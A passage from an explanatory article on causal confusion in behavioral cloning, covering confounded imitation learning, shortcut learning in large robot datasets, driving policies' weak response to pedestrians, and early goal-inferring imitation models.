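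Trying out policies nearly closed the gap on the two control problems within tens of attempts. A rival method, which compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's, needed about 1,500 attempts on one of them. Trying out policies also removed the effect of the planted cue in two of the three Atari games and reduced it in the third. Asking the expert helped on the control problems but not in the games.

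De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in simplified settings. Trying out policies also requires a score for each attempt, which demonstrations don't provide. On a real road, it would mean letting bad policies drive. Later methods tried to avoid these problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that repeat the previous action, and its method requires no practice in the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting conditions instead of asking an expert.

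### How this differs from overimitation

The driving policy has mistaken which observation led to the demonstrator's action, while a child who copies a useless tap is unsure which action led to the outcome. These are different problems, but the same kinds of evidence can help with both.

| Evidence | Child with a musical toy | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | Show whether music still plays when an action changes | Help if the light and the hazard occur separately |
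| Intervention | The child leaves out an action and listens | Someone switches on the light and watches the driver, or the policy drives with the light covered |
| Asking the demonstrator | The adult says whether the action is needed | The driver says what to do in a given situation |

The child can find out which steps matter by trying the toy without the adult. Testing a policy with the light covered shows whether it drives well, which is only indirect evidence of why the driver braked. Including too much is also less harmful for the child, who still gets the music after copying every step and wastes only a little effort, whereas a policy that uses every observation may fail to brake.

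More recordings of the same kind may not help the policy. In a control problem with a car, de Haan and colleagues measured how much each feature revealed about the expert's action. Two real causes provided 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information, and the planted cue 0.65. Statistical methods for finding causes would rely on how much information each feature adds once the previous situation and action are known. That amount was below 0.03 bits for all three features, and highest for the planted cue. The car's present position follows almost entirely from where it was and what it did a moment ago, so even a real cause seems to add nothing.

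### When the demonstrator sees something the learner can't

The policy that copies the brake light has the pedestrian in its input. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a learner whose input lacks the real cue. A drone films cars on a highway and records their speeds and positions, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see.

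They reduce this to a puzzle in which every variable is 0 or 1. Let Z be what the drone records and L be the tail light. The right action is 1 if Z and L match and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always scores 1. Since L is equally likely to match Z or not, the driver in the footage chooses each action half the time, whatever Z is. A clone that reproduces those frequencies perfectly scores 0.5 on average. More footage wouldn't raise the score, and neither would any other rule that uses Z alone.

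Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also prove when a diagram of causes and effects guarantees that a clone can match the demonstrator. The learner needs observations that account for every hidden link between the demonstrator's choice and the outcome, other than the effect of the choice itself. The tail light breaks this condition because it influences both the driver's action and whether that action is right. If the driver reacted to the light only out of habit and it made no difference to the outcome, the clone could do just as well without seeing it.

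Adding an observation can do harm here too. In a synthetic test based on highway recordings, the learner could also see whether a car on the left was braking. That car responds to the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the outcome. If the left car brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather becomes a more likely explanation. Using the left car's braking therefore creates a misleading link between the driver's choice and the weather. The distribution of outcomes differed from the driver's by 0.29 for a clone that used this observation and by 0.002 for one that ignored it. The researchers knew the correct diagram, but anyone working with real footage would have to supply one.

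*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees, and uses the history of each demonstration to separate their effects. The method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

In the nursery story, the reader could learn from the coworker's extra knowledge by inferring what he must have believed when he made his choice. Behavioral cloning makes no such inference, so it treats the effects of the demonstrator's private knowledge as unexplained variation.

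### Do larger datasets solve the problem?

Robot policies now learn from far more demonstrations, but the way researchers assemble the data can create new misleading cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined a collection of over a million episodes from many separate projects, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different project.

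For two projects with no tasks or camera views in common, Xing and colleagues measure how strongly the view is tied to the task as

4 ÷ (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and views within the projects, in bits. If each project has one task and one view, C is 0 and the view completely determines the task. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common views, C is 4 and the measure falls to 1/2. This assumes that tasks and views vary independently within each project. When the researchers increased the number of views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, one policy's success in new combinations dropped to zero.

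They also trained a real robot arm on two objects, filming each from a different camera position. When the robot was asked for one object but the camera was in the position used for the other, it often went for the wrong one. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, worked better than adding artificial images of the missing views.

| Training data | Reliance on camera view (0 to 1) | Success in new combinations |
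|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.60 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both views | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images of the missing views | 0.15 | 55% |

Later models still have the problem. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in a simulator, five of the models almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts, although its internal processing of the object's name focused on the new location.

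To find out why, the researchers blocked routes by which the instruction could affect the movement. Before any blocking, π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times in 200 by a stricter count. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route from words to movement raised it to 64. The model was therefore using the image, but a learned link between the instruction and the old location usually overrode it. Strengthening the image route and weakening the direct one, without retraining, raised task success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on a larger test.

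Other remedies change what the policy learns from. In a real-robot task in *CUPID* (2025), the background colour was linked to how the robot pulled a book off a shelf. Removing the demonstrations that caused failures led to an 84 per cent success rate. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking, which provide some of the information about the demonstrator's reasons that ordinary cloning lacks.

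In modern driving policies, the car's own motion can be a misleading cue like the brake light. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that policies can plan from this motion instead of from the scene around the car. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six released policies respond to pedestrians. They edited a pedestrian out of real images and compared the routes planned with and without the pedestrian. In 787 cases, the route planned without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of that person. When the pedestrian was visible, the policy moved its route by at least half a metre and passed at least half a metre farther from the person in only 15 of those cases (1.9 per cent). In a separate comparison, making the image look like night changed the plans two to four times as much as removing the pedestrian did.

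This is good evidence that the plans depended too little on the pedestrian, but it doesn't show which cue they followed instead. The policies never controlled a car in the test, so a later correction wouldn't have counted. One had trained only in simulation, and at least two had used reinforcement learning as well as demonstrations, so cloning may not be the whole cause.

### Early robots that looked for a goal

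Researchers had proposed other designs well before these models. Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007), in *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, describe four stages of imitation in terms of probability, from random movement to inferring intentions. The last stage is based partly on an experiment in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a dumbbell apart, but the adult's hands slipped. The infants tried to pull it apart themselves, whereas a clone trained on that demonstration would learn to copy the slip.

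Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, let a simulated learner weigh three preferences for each action:

Q = λB × QB + λE × QE + λI × QI

QB is higher for actions that take less effort, QE for those that reproduce the result, and QI for those that fit the demonstrator's inferred intention. The weights λ add up to 1. Suppose an adult lights a lamp with her head while her hands are free. Using a hand is easier, so QB is 1 for the hand and 0 for the head. QE is 1 for both, because either one lights the lamp. The learner infers that she meant to use her head, since she could have used a hand, so QI is 1 for the head and 0 for the hand. The weighted total is λE + λI for the head and λB + λE for the hand, so the learner copies the head touch only if λI is greater than λB. If the adult's hands are occupied, QI no longer favours the head, and the learner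 uses a hand.

The model reproduces the original lamp results, but Lopes and colleagues offer no method for choosing the weights. Their learner also starts with a list of possible situations and what each action does in them. Behaviour cloning needs no such list, so it is much easier to apply to driving on a busy street.
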